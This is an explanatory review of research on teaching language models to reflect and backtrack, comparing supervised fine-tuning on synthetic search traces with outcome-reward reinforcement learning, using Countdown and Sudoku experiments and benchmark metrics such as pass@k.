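# Teaching language models to reflect and backtrack: fine-tuning on synthetic traces compared with reinforcement learning

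## What reflection and backtracking are, and two ways to train them

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working, called a long chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. A long chain of thought often runs to thousands of tokens, the words or parts of words in which a language model writes. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its length and also by what the model does in it, which is to explore several paths, return to an earlier point when one proves wrong, and detect and correct mistakes in its intermediate steps.

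Developers have two main ways to train this behaviour into a model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect or generate example texts that include doubts and dead ends, and train the model to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning on outcome rewards (RL), the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to specify what reflection looks like. Many developers combine the two by running a short SFT stage, which some papers call a cold start, before RL. Researchers still disagree about how much the written examples contribute and whether RL would have produced the behaviour without them.

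### Words, detection and recovery

Self-reflection is a passage in which the model assesses what it has written. Backtracking is abandoning the current line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier step or from the start. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe backtracking as a move from state $s_i$ to an earlier state $s_j$, with $j < i$, where a state is the partial solution at that point. They distinguish the check that finds a dead end from the recovery that follows. A model can do one without the other, for example by judging a step wrong but continuing from it, or by abandoning a line of reasoning that was sound.

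Writing the words of reflection is different from both reflecting and backtracking. Researchers often count reflections by searching for cues such as "wait" or "actually". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies partly on such cues and acknowledges that some matches may be superficial hedges, while the search misses changes of course that the model never puts into words. A model trained on enough texts containing "wait" can learn to write "wait" whether or not an error comes before it.

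In early tests, detecting an error looked harder than correcting it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) asked five models of that time to name the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning, or to report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right in 52.87% of cases. When told where the mistake was, models could usually correct the answer. Newer results are better, at least on easy material. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one error in each of a set of arithmetic chains and equation solutions, then measured the distance between the step a small Qwen model flagged and the actual faulty step. A substantial share of the answers identified the exact step, and a small number pointed to later steps.

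A model may also miss errors in its own text that it can detect elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let 14 models without reasoning training continue. On average, they reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that gap by 89.3%, so a cue word can trigger a real correction. However, planted errors are easier for the models to catch than errors they make themselves. When Tsui presented the models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

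### Countdown: one puzzle, two texts

Much of the early work on backtracking used Countdown, a number game in which simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has failed. The player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Every operation replaces two numbers with their result. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) count 1,152 possible paths for a game with four numbers, multiplying the number of pairs by the 4 operations at each step, or (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4). The same calculation gives 48 paths for three numbers.

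Suppose a solver has to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8, using each number once. Adding 4 and 8 looks promising, since 12 is half of 24. But it leaves 12 and 6, which give 18, 6, 72 or 2. The solver has to go back to the start and choose another first move. The only one that works is 8 − 4 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

A search trace is a text that records a search in order, including the wrong branches and the returns from them:

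```
Target 24. Numbers 4, 6, 8
Try 4 + 8 = 12. Left: 6, 12
12 + 6 = 18. Not 24
12 - 6 = 6. Not 24
12 × 6 = 72. Not 24
12 ÷ 6 = 2. Not 24
Go back to 4, 6, 8
Try 8 - 4 = 4. Left: 4, 6
4 × 6 = 24. Solved
```

A direct solution contains only the steps that lead to the correct answer:

```
Target 24. Numbers 4, 6, 8
Try 8 - 4 = 4. Left: 4, 6
4 × 6 = 24. Solved
```

By Cai and colleagues' definition, the trace contains one backtrack, a return from a wrong branch to the last sound decision point. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on traces of roughly this kind. Qin and colleagues made their direct solutions by keeping only the correct path from the traces, so that both of their models learned the same notation.

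### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the example text and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded token, given the problem and the example's earlier tokens. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the sum. When the example texts come from a stronger model, the procedure is a form of distillation.

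This formula does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. The search trace above opens with 4 + 8 = 12, so training on it raises the probability of that move at the start of that puzzle. Training on the direct solution instead raises the probability of 8 − 4. As Qin and colleagues observe, a model that learns by next-token prediction imitates the whole trace, "including making the mistake before fixing it".

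One remedy is to keep the mistakes in the text the model reads but leave them out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each token's loss term by a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for a wrong first answer and 1 for the critique and revision after it. *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which turns search trees into mathematical reasoning, trains on every token. A mask might not suit a search trace, because a bad branch can contain a correct check, such as "12 × 6 = 72. Not 24", and masking the whole branch would leave that check out of the loss too.

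### Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards

RL has no example text. The model writes an attempt $y$, and a reward $r(x, y)$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximises the average reward, and the direction in which to change the parameters is the policy gradient ("policy" is the term in this field for the model that makes the choices):

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

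*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the gradient of SFT, and the two are closely related. Both make certain texts more probable. SFT uses texts from a fixed collection, all weighted equally, while RL uses texts that the model has just written, weighted by the reward.

With rewards of 1 and 0, failed attempts drop out of the formula. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes use of them by letting the model attempt each problem several times and comparing every attempt with the group. In its simplest version the advantage of attempt $i$, which takes the place of the reward in the gradient, is

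$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Suppose the model tries the puzzle four times and succeeds once, so the mean reward is 0.25. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which turns the advantages into +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this gives extra weight to problems where almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. They also object to dividing by the length of the attempt, another common step. With an advantage of −0.25, the penalty per token is then 0.0025 for a wrong attempt of 100 tokens and 0.00025 for one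 of 1,000 tokens. This alone can make wrong answers grow longer, so growing length during RL is weak evidence that a model reflects more. Kim and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so if the successful attempt were the search trace above, RL would reward 4 + 8 = 12 along with everything else. This tends to even out over many attempts, because a first move becomes more likely only if attempts that begin with it succeed more often than average. SFT on a fixed set of traces doesn't correct for this.

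RL has a different weakness. If all four attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In discussing the choice of starting model, Liu and colleagues likewise point out that RL cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer. This is the best argument for a warm-up. A model with a search prior, meaning a tendency to reflect and backtrack before RL begins, may occasionally solve a problem it would otherwise always fail, and RL can build on that success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no warm-up and started RL straight after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The base model, meaning the model before the training under study, therefore matters a good deal. Some experiments start from a model that is only pretrained, and others from an instruction-tuned one, which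 has been trained further to follow requests.

### Whose mistakes the model learns from

Training data is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it, and off-policy otherwise. The attempts in RL are on-policy, while traces from a search program or another model are off-policy. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), off-policy data is attractive because it can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably generate by itself, which is useful for teaching backtracking.

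A drawback of fine-tuning on synthetic traces is that the model learns to continue text that someone else began, but in use it continues its own. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model then drifts into situations that its training examples did not cover, and how errors compound from there. For example, a model trained to backtrack from a search program's dead ends may not recognise the ones it tends to reach itself.

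### Measures and benchmarks

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts as $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.25$ and $k = 8$ that is 90%. In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute, as *QuestA* (2025) does,

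$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

One success in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.5.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. It notes that RL usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k, because the model concentrates on its most likely solution and stops sampling unlikely ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) warns that a high pass@k can be misleading in mathematics, since a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

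Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt. Maj@8 avoids this assumption by having the model answer eight times and submit its most common answer. A model that is right on a quarter of its attempts still submits the correct answer if its wrong answers differ from one another, but not if they are mostly the same.

Three sets of competition problems recur in the experiments on mathematics.

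| Benchmark | Problems | Effect of one problem on the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points |

MATH-500 is a set of problems that OpenAI selected from a larger collection of mixed difficulty. AMC and AIME are American school competitions. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that every AIME answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, which makes answers easy to check by program. Some papers, including *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025), use "AMC" for a different set of 83 problems from 2022 and 2023.

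Small test sets give noisy scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 percentage points. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 were among the noisiest benchmarks, so a three-point gap between single runs on AIME 2024 is very weak evidence that one model is better. Kim and colleagues average pass@1 on these two benchmarks over 16 runs.

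### The comparisons that matter

A researcher could test whether a model learns anything from written-out backtracking by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one on texts with backtracking and the other on direct solutions. Running RL on both resulting models would show whether training on backtracking gives RL a better start. Running RL on the base model without an SFT warm-up would show whether the SFT stage was worthwhile. Kim and colleagues made the first two comparisons with texts from the same search trees, and Cai and colleagues compared RL without SFT to RL after warm-ups with different numbers of backtracks.

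All of these runs should use the same amount of computation. Giving each model the same number of problems doesn't ensure this, because the search trace for 4, 6 and 8 has nine lines and the direct solution has three, so the backtracking model trains on more tokens. It also writes more when it answers. Qin and colleagues point out that the computation needed to generate a text grows with the square of its length, because the model relates each new token to all earlier ones. They therefore compare one long search with as many short attempts as the same computation allows. In training, a developer who skips the warm-up should use that computation for more RL. Otherwise, the model with the warm-up may do better simply because it had more training.

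## Training on written-out searches in a number game

Gandhi and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. They argued that language models' training data rarely contains useful mistakes, because most texts record the outcome of someone's thinking and leave out the false starts. Their method, Stream of Search, trains a model on text that includes the false starts.

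Other researchers had already trained models on records of a process. In ordinary imitation learning, a model sees a situation and the action an expert took in it. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) added the intermediate computations that led to the action, such as the steps of a planning program. On navigation, manipulation and game tasks, the resulting models did better in unfamiliar set-ups, though predicting the extra steps took more computation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) used a longer record, the whole history of an RL program getting better at a task. A model trained on many such histories could improve from attempt to attempt without any change to its parameters. The closest forerunner is Searchformer, a planning model. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it to imitate the execution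 log of A\*, a standard program for finding shortest paths, and then fine-tuned it on shorter logs that still ended in an optimal plan. The fine-tuned model needed fewer search steps than their A\* program. Whereas Searchformer learned from a single search procedure, Gandhi and colleagues mixed several, hoping that a model would learn to choose among them and perhaps find new ones.

### Writing a search as text

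A search problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and the possible sequences of moves form a tree. In Countdown, a state is the list of numbers still available. Gandhi and colleagues describe search with a small vocabulary of operations on this tree. The solver expands a state by generating the states that one move can reach, uses a heuristic to estimate how far each is from the goal, and prunes the unpromising ones. It then chooses which state to explore next, backtracks when necessary, and checks whether it has reached the goal.

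The traces spell out the current state, the goal, the choice of the next state, the backtracking and the goal check, but omit the heuristic's values and the pruning. Gandhi and colleagues expected that leaving these out would lead a model to form its own internal way of judging states, which later training could improve.

In this format, the search for 24 from 4, 6 and 8 looks roughly like this, with two of the four failed attempts cut:

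```
Current State: 24:[4, 6, 8], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 4+8=12, Resulting Numbers: [6, 12]
Generated Node #0,0: 24:[6, 12] Operation: 4+8=12
Moving to Node #0,0
Current State: 24:[6, 12], Operations: ['4+8=12']
Exploring Operation: 6+12=18, Resulting Numbers: [18]
18,24 unequal: No Solution
Moving to Node #0,0
Current State: 24:[6, 12], Operations: ['4+8=12']
Exploring Operation: 12-6=6, Resulting Numbers: [6]
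6,24 unequal: No Solution
Moving to Node #0
Current State: 24:[4, 6, 8], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 8-4=4, Resulting Numbers: [6, 4]
Generated Node #0,1: 24:[6, 4] Operation: 8-4=4
Moving to Node #0,1
Current State: 24:[6, 4], Operations: ['8-4=4']
Exploring Operation: 6*4=24, Resulting Numbers: [24]
24,24 equal: Goal Reached
```

Node #0 is the starting state and #0,0 is its first child. The trace uses "Moving to Node" for steps both forward and back. After each step back, it writes out the restored state in full, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct which numbers it had before taking the wrong branch.

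Gandhi and colleagues generated the training traces with 12 simple solvers, which combined six search methods with two heuristics. One method was depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The other five were versions of breadth-first search, which looks at all the options on one level before going deeper. These versions kept between one and five branches at each expansion. The sum heuristic measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the multiply heuristic measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of the target.

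These heuristics can mislead a solver. The winning first move, 8 − 4, leaves 6 and 4, whose sum of 10 is 14 short of 24. The sum heuristic ranks 4 + 6, 4 + 8 and 6 + 8 higher, since each leaves numbers that add up to 18. A breadth-first solver that keeps three branches would therefore discard the only route to the answer at the first step. The multiply heuristic ranks 8 − 4 much higher than the sum heuristic does, because 10 is only 2 away from 8 and 12, both factors of 24.

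About 57% of the 500,000 traces (285,501) reached the target, and the failed searches stayed in the training data. All games had four numbers and a target between 10 and 100, and a tenth of the targets appeared only in the test. Traces for games with five numbers could run to 60,000 tokens, but the model could handle only 4,096.

### Traces against direct solutions

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch, without pretraining on ordinary text. Both learned from the same 500,000 problems for the same number of training steps, one from the traces and the other from direct solutions, which were all correct. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of the problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on direct solutions. The trace model also solved 49.00% of problems with targets it had never seen in training, so it had not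 simply memorised how to reach particular targets.

The model trained on search traces scored much higher despite seeing fewer correct examples, but the scoring also gave it more chances. A trace counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in it, and successful traces covered about 75 states on average, whereas the other model outputs a single path. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the trace model saw many more tokens. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to run a search in text. Judging whether the search is worth its length requires an equal-compute comparison, which Qin and colleagues made.

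The trace model's searches only partly matched those of any one solver. Gandhi and colleagues scored the overlap in visited states from 0 to 1, and the model's scores against the individual solvers ranged from 0.27 to 0.57. Its accuracy was slightly below the solvers' average, but its task was harder, because the computer does a solver's arithmetic while the model has to predict every result. It made 2.2 arithmetic errors per trace, but it almost always kept track of its position in the search tree, jumping to a state without a parent in fewer than one trace in a hundred.

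### Problems that the solvers had failed

A model that only imitates weak solvers might never outperform them, so Gandhi and colleagues added a second stage and tried two methods for it. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model attempts problems from the training set, and its correct traces become the examples for another round of SFT. They collected 100,000 correct traces per round, and accuracy stopped rising after three rounds. The other method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), is a form of RL. Its reward depended on the trace's correctness and length.

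| Model | Solved, familiar targets | Solved, new targets | Arithmetic errors per trace | States explored when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 51.3% | 49.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| Traces, then STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 1.9 | 66 |
| Traces, then APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 0.7 | 65 |

The last two columns are for familiar targets. The gains are modest, and part of them may come from better arithmetic. APA cut arithmetic errors by more than two thirds, which would raise the score even if the model searched as before. The search also seems to have changed. Both improved models visited more of the states that the multiply heuristic favours, and the APA model overlapped less with the solvers overall.

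Gandhi and colleagues then tested the improved models on 10,000 training problems whose original trace had ended in failure. The models solved about 36% of them, but each trace came from only one of the 12 solvers, and another might have succeeded. The models also solved about 4% of a second set of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 solvers could solve. This second result is better evidence for the suggestion that the models had discovered new strategies. Still, the solvers fail because they prune parts of the search. A program that tries all 1,152 paths solves every four-number game that has a solution, so the models had outdone some deliberately limited solvers on a problem that is easy for an ordinary computer.

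### Using known solutions to steer the search

A model that imitates wasteful searches will tend to search wastefully. Moon, Park and Song, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, used the known solution of each training problem to produce better traces. They first gave the model the opening steps of the solution as a hint. The model solved many more problems that way, but it would have been unlikely to write such traces unaided, which is again the difficulty with off-policy data.

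Guided reinforced self-training, or Guided-ReST, inserts the solution into a search that the model has begun. Suppose the model has listed 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 as first moves for the puzzle above and is making no progress with 4 + 6. The procedure picks one of the listed moves at random, say 4 + 8, and replaces it with 8 − 4 from the known solution. It cuts the trace there and has the model continue from 6 and 4. It inserts longer solutions in the same way, one step at a time. The finished trace contains some of the model's wrong branches but leads from them to the answer. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these traces and repeated the procedure over several rounds.

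They used Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained Meta model with about a billion parameters, to compare Guided-ReST with plain ReST, which, like STaR, keeps only the model's own successful traces. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for familiar targets.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver traces only | 55.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Then ReST | 62.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Then Guided-ReST | 62.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

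The guidance made almost no difference in single attempts but a 20-point difference over 32 attempts, and the scores for new targets were nearly the same. ReST raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which suggests that it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

The extra coverage seems to have helped later RL. Moon and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used RL method, on the different models. Starting from the guided model gave the highest accuracy and needed about half as many tokens, while starting from the ReST model was no better than starting from the one trained on solver traces alone. A likely reason is that the guided model left RL fewer problems on which every attempt fails. With 32 attempts per problem, these would be about 3% of problems, against about 23% for the ReST model. The two models were level on pass@1, so that metric would not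 have predicted the difference. Moon and colleagues also got better results when RL treated each whole line of the trace as one action than when it treated every token as a separate action, as is usual for language models.

### A token for backtracking

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did not train the model on whole searches. In the 2026 conference version, they argue that models trained on traces imitate search only superficially. When a search program backtracks, it restores an earlier state and drops the later one. A language model can only add text, so the abandoned branch stays in its context. Yang and colleagues blame this for the invalid loops and wrong states in such models' output.

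They are right about the mechanics, but a model may still be able to backtrack in text. The traces in Stream of Search repeat the earlier state after every return to it, and the model trained on them rarely jumped to a state that did not exist. Most of its errors were in arithmetic. The length of the traces is a stronger objection, because every abandoned branch adds tokens that the model has to process for the rest of the trace.

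Self-backtracking, as Yang and colleagues call their method, adds a special token to the model's vocabulary that means "go back one step". Half of the 500,000 training examples are direct solutions. Each of the others consists of the correct opening of a solution, one wrong step, and the backtrack token. For 4, 6 and 8, an example might read 8 − 4 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, then the token. Write $p$ for the correct opening, $e$ for the wrong step and $\beta$ for the backtrack token. The loss for such an example is

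$$L_{\text{back}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\beta \mid x, p, e).$$

Training keeps the wrong step in the model's context but masks it from the loss, so the model does not learn to make the mistake. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues used three kinds of wrong step: a fifth of the examples took a wrong turn in the search, two fifths contained a false calculation, and two fifths used an unavailable number. Most of the backtracking data therefore taught the model to notice slips, which is easier than recognising a dead end.

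When the trained model answers questions, a separate program runs the search. It samples $N$ continuations and keeps those without a backtrack token as candidates. It picks $\sqrt{N}$ of those with the token, deletes the last step of each and has the model continue from there. It repeats this up to $b$ times, then returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability per token. Deleting the wrong step removes it from the context, which answers the objection about fixed history, but the model now only detects the error, while the program carries out the recovery.

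Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on familiar targets. After training on direct solutions alone, it reached 28.60% accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer and always takes its most probable next token. Adding the backtracking examples raised this only to 28.92%. With the search program and $N = 32$, accuracy rose to 70.66% at $b = 0$ and 73.54% at $b = 1$. At $b = 0$ the program never backtracks. It takes 32 samples, drops those in which the model has flagged an error, and chooses among the rest. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from sampling and filtering, and one round of backtracking adds about three points. More rounds added little because the new continuations were too similar. Yang and colleagues also tested a separately trained reward model as the judge. Accuracy was 41.26% when it chose among 8 answers but only 25.60% among 32, probably because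 a larger pool contains more wrong answers that happen to score well.

Oddly, the larger Llama 3.2 3B did worse under the same search, with 68.76%. The gap was even wider in the 2025 version. The larger model calculated more accurately but failed to reach the target more often.

In a last stage, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions that the search had found. After three rounds, greedy decoding alone solved 79.63% of the problems, averaged over familiar and new targets, with answers of 34 tokens on average. They report 55.45% and 3,160 tokens for Stream of Search. Their best Countdown model thus writes out no search, although a search produced its training examples. The model that scored 28.60% also wrote direct solutions, so this approach can work well on the puzzle if the model is trained on the right solutions, and for long enough. This weakens the case that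 a model needs to write out its search to do well at Countdown. Yang and colleagues also list two models trained by RL, TinyZero and Mini-R1, at 61.80% and 50.00%, but these come from separate projects and provide little evidence on how RL compares with SFT under equal conditions.

Results on mazes were similar. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B with Searchformer's method and tested it on 30-by-30 grids. Imitating A\* traces raised accuracy from 50.8% with direct solutions to 88.1%, but the answers averaged 7,953 tokens. Self-backtracking reached 83.0% with greedy decoding, using 239 tokens, and 95.6% after three rounds of training on its own successes, using 256 tokens.

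### From Countdown to mathematics

Every method here relies on the fact that a short program can list all the legal moves in Countdown. Such a program can generate half a million searches, or find the correct solution used to steer a search. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a symbolic solver is not always available. No program can list the sensible next steps in a competition mathematics problem, so a search tree over solutions needs a language model to propose them.

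Checking is also much easier in Countdown, because a result can be compared with the target number. A competition problem provides no such target, and a wrong argument may look sound for several pages. Returning to an earlier state is simpler in Countdown too, since a short list of numbers describes it completely. A model could therefore become good at Countdown searches without learning to detect a doubtful step in a proof.

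The models were small, from 250 million to 3 billion parameters in the puzzle experiments, and none of these papers tested them on mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues name transfer between domains, and from formal to informal ones, as an open question. Their experiments could hardly have settled it, since they trained their model only on Countdown. In their one experiment outside the puzzle, Moon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair its own computer programs, with each step a whole attempt at a program instead of a single move. On CodeContests, pass@1 was 4.5% before training, 9.4% after ReST and 10.5% after Guided-ReST. On CodeForces the two methods tied at 9.7%. At 32 attempts, Guided-ReST led ReST by 3.5 points on CodeContests and 1.7 on CodeForces, compared with 20 on Countdown.

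## Backtracking against repeated sampling at equal compute

The model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on search traces solved twice as many Countdown puzzles as the one trained on direct solutions, but its answers were far longer. The second model could have used the same computation to make more attempts. In April 2025, Qin and colleagues compared these two uses of computation on Countdown and Sudoku. One model writes a single long search with backtracking. The other writes many short solutions independently, and a program picks out a correct one if there is any. Researchers call the second method best-of-n sampling, and with a perfect checker its score is pass@n.

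### Two models for each puzzle

Qin and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on puzzle texts alone. The main Countdown models had 17 million parameters and the main Sudoku models 38 million. For Countdown, they ran a depth-first search with the sum heuristic on 500,000 four-number puzzles, and it solved 57%. The backtracking model was trained on all 500,000 search traces, including the failed ones, while the direct model was trained only on the correct paths from the about 285,000 solved puzzles.

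The Sudoku boards were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The search program ruled out digits with seven techniques that human solvers use, then guessed a digit for a cell and backtracked if the guess led to a contradiction. It solved 98% of three million boards, and 2.8 million went into training. In one trace, the program has to put 3 or 9 in a cell of the top row. It tries 3, then tries both possible digits in another cell, and each time some cell is left without a legal digit. It returns to the first cell and writes 9. The direct solution gives the 9 without justifying it.

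The test used 200 new puzzles of each kind and gave no partial credit. Qin and colleagues let the backtracking model generate between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and drew varying numbers of samples from the direct model. They matched computation only at test time. The Countdown direct model was trained on fewer puzzles and much shorter texts, although they trained every model until its loss on held-out puzzles stopped falling. This difference probably favoured backtracking, if it had any effect.

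### The price of a long trace

The measure of computation was FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. For $N$ texts of $T$ tokens each, Qin and colleagues estimate

$$\text{FLOPs} = N \cdot L\left(c\,T + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the model, $d$ is their width and $c$ is the fixed cost per token in each layer. The second term is the quadratic cost of relating each token to the earlier ones, and it makes one long text more expensive than several short ones with the same total length.

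For the 17-million-parameter model, $L$ is 8, $d$ is 512 and $c$ is about 2.2 million. One trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 107 billion operations, and sixteen answers of 256 tokens take about 75 billion. The long trace therefore uses 43% more compute for the same number of tokens. This handicap is fairly small when the budgets being compared differ by much larger factors. At this scale, most of the compute in a long search comes from the number of tokens in it.

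### Opposite results

On Countdown, the direct model with repeated sampling beat the backtracking model at every budget. Each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points to the direct model's accuracy. The backtracking model gained less and less from longer traces, and at 4,096 tokens it solved 102 of the 200 puzzles, or 51%. Besides the quadratic cost, Qin and colleagues suspect that the backtracking model had trouble keeping track of the states it had already visited.

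On Sudoku, the backtracking model did better than repeated sampling, even though its training text was the same kind as for Countdown and was made in much the same way. We therefore need to explain both why backtracking lost on Countdown and what is different about Sudoku.

### Imitating a poor search

One cause of the loss is that the backtracking model learned the search program's strategy along with its backtracking. To test this, Qin and colleagues examined the puzzles that each model solved. For the search program and the backtracking model, they counted the wrong final numbers reached before the right one. For the direct model, they counted the samples it needed. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the search program also made many. The direct model needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved, far fewer than the other two needed.

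They also compared the set $A$ of puzzles that a model solves within a given number of mistakes with the set $B$ that the search program solves within the same number, using the Jaccard index $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The index was high for the backtracking model and low for the direct model. However, the index alone is not enough to infer a model's strategy, because a model that solves every puzzle in $B$ and an equal number of others scores only 0.5.

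 The mistake counts are the better evidence.

Training on traces from a better search method might fix this, so Qin and colleagues tried alternatives. Breadth-first searches that kept few branches gave short traces but missed more solutions, while those that kept many branches gave long traces. No single method clearly beat depth-first search. They then trained a model on a mixture of 32 search strategies, following Stream of Search. It did better than the original backtracking model and came close to the accuracy of the searches it imitated, but it did not outperform the direct model.

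### Writing out too much

The other cause is verbosity. A model that has to write down every search step gets no practice in doing any of them internally. Qin and colleagues guessed that a Countdown model could look one step ahead without writing it out, so they trained another model on traces that skip the last step of each branch. The new model performed about as well as the direct one. At the largest budget it solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, while the model trained on full traces solved 102.

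The paper describes the 124 puzzles as a superset of the 102, but its table shows that the new model solved only 83 of the 102, plus 41 others. Part of the improvement also has a simpler explanation, which is that shorter branches let the model fit more of them into 4,096 tokens, so it can search further even if it judges each branch no better than before. Under either explanation, the full traces were wasteful, and a developer who writes search traces has to decide how much of the search to include.

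### Model size and the depth of the search

Qin and colleagues trained models of 3, 17, 38 and 144 million parameters. On Countdown, the direct models improved with size and the backtracking models did not, so the gap between them widened. This is probably because the backtracking models were trained on traces of a search that solves 57% of puzzles, and a model that imitated it perfectly would also solve 57%. The Sudoku search solved nearly every board, so the backtracking models had more room to improve, and they did improve with size. They stayed ahead of the direct models, though by less at large compute budgets.

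Countdown and Sudoku therefore differ in the quality of the search as well as in the structure of the puzzle. Qin and colleagues mainly emphasize the structure. A four-number Countdown game ends after three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. They changed each puzzle to test the effect of depth.

Adding a fifth number to Countdown would have made the search tree only one step deeper but raised the number of paths from 1,152 to 46,080. The study instead stacked two games. The player gets eight numbers, has to make the fifth from the first four, and then uses the last four to reach the target. The direct model's lead shrank considerably, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. For Sudoku, the study made the search shallower by filling in ten more cells per board. The backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million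 was unclear. With 200 test puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

Depth should matter because each added game multiplies the number of attempts needed in repeated sampling but only adds to it in a sequential search. Suppose a direct model solves a single game in a quarter of its attempts. In a stacked game, it has to get both halves right in the same attempt, which happens one time in 16 if the halves are independent. A model that searches in sequence can finish the first half, keep the result and go on to the second, so it needs about four tries for each half, or eight half-games in all.

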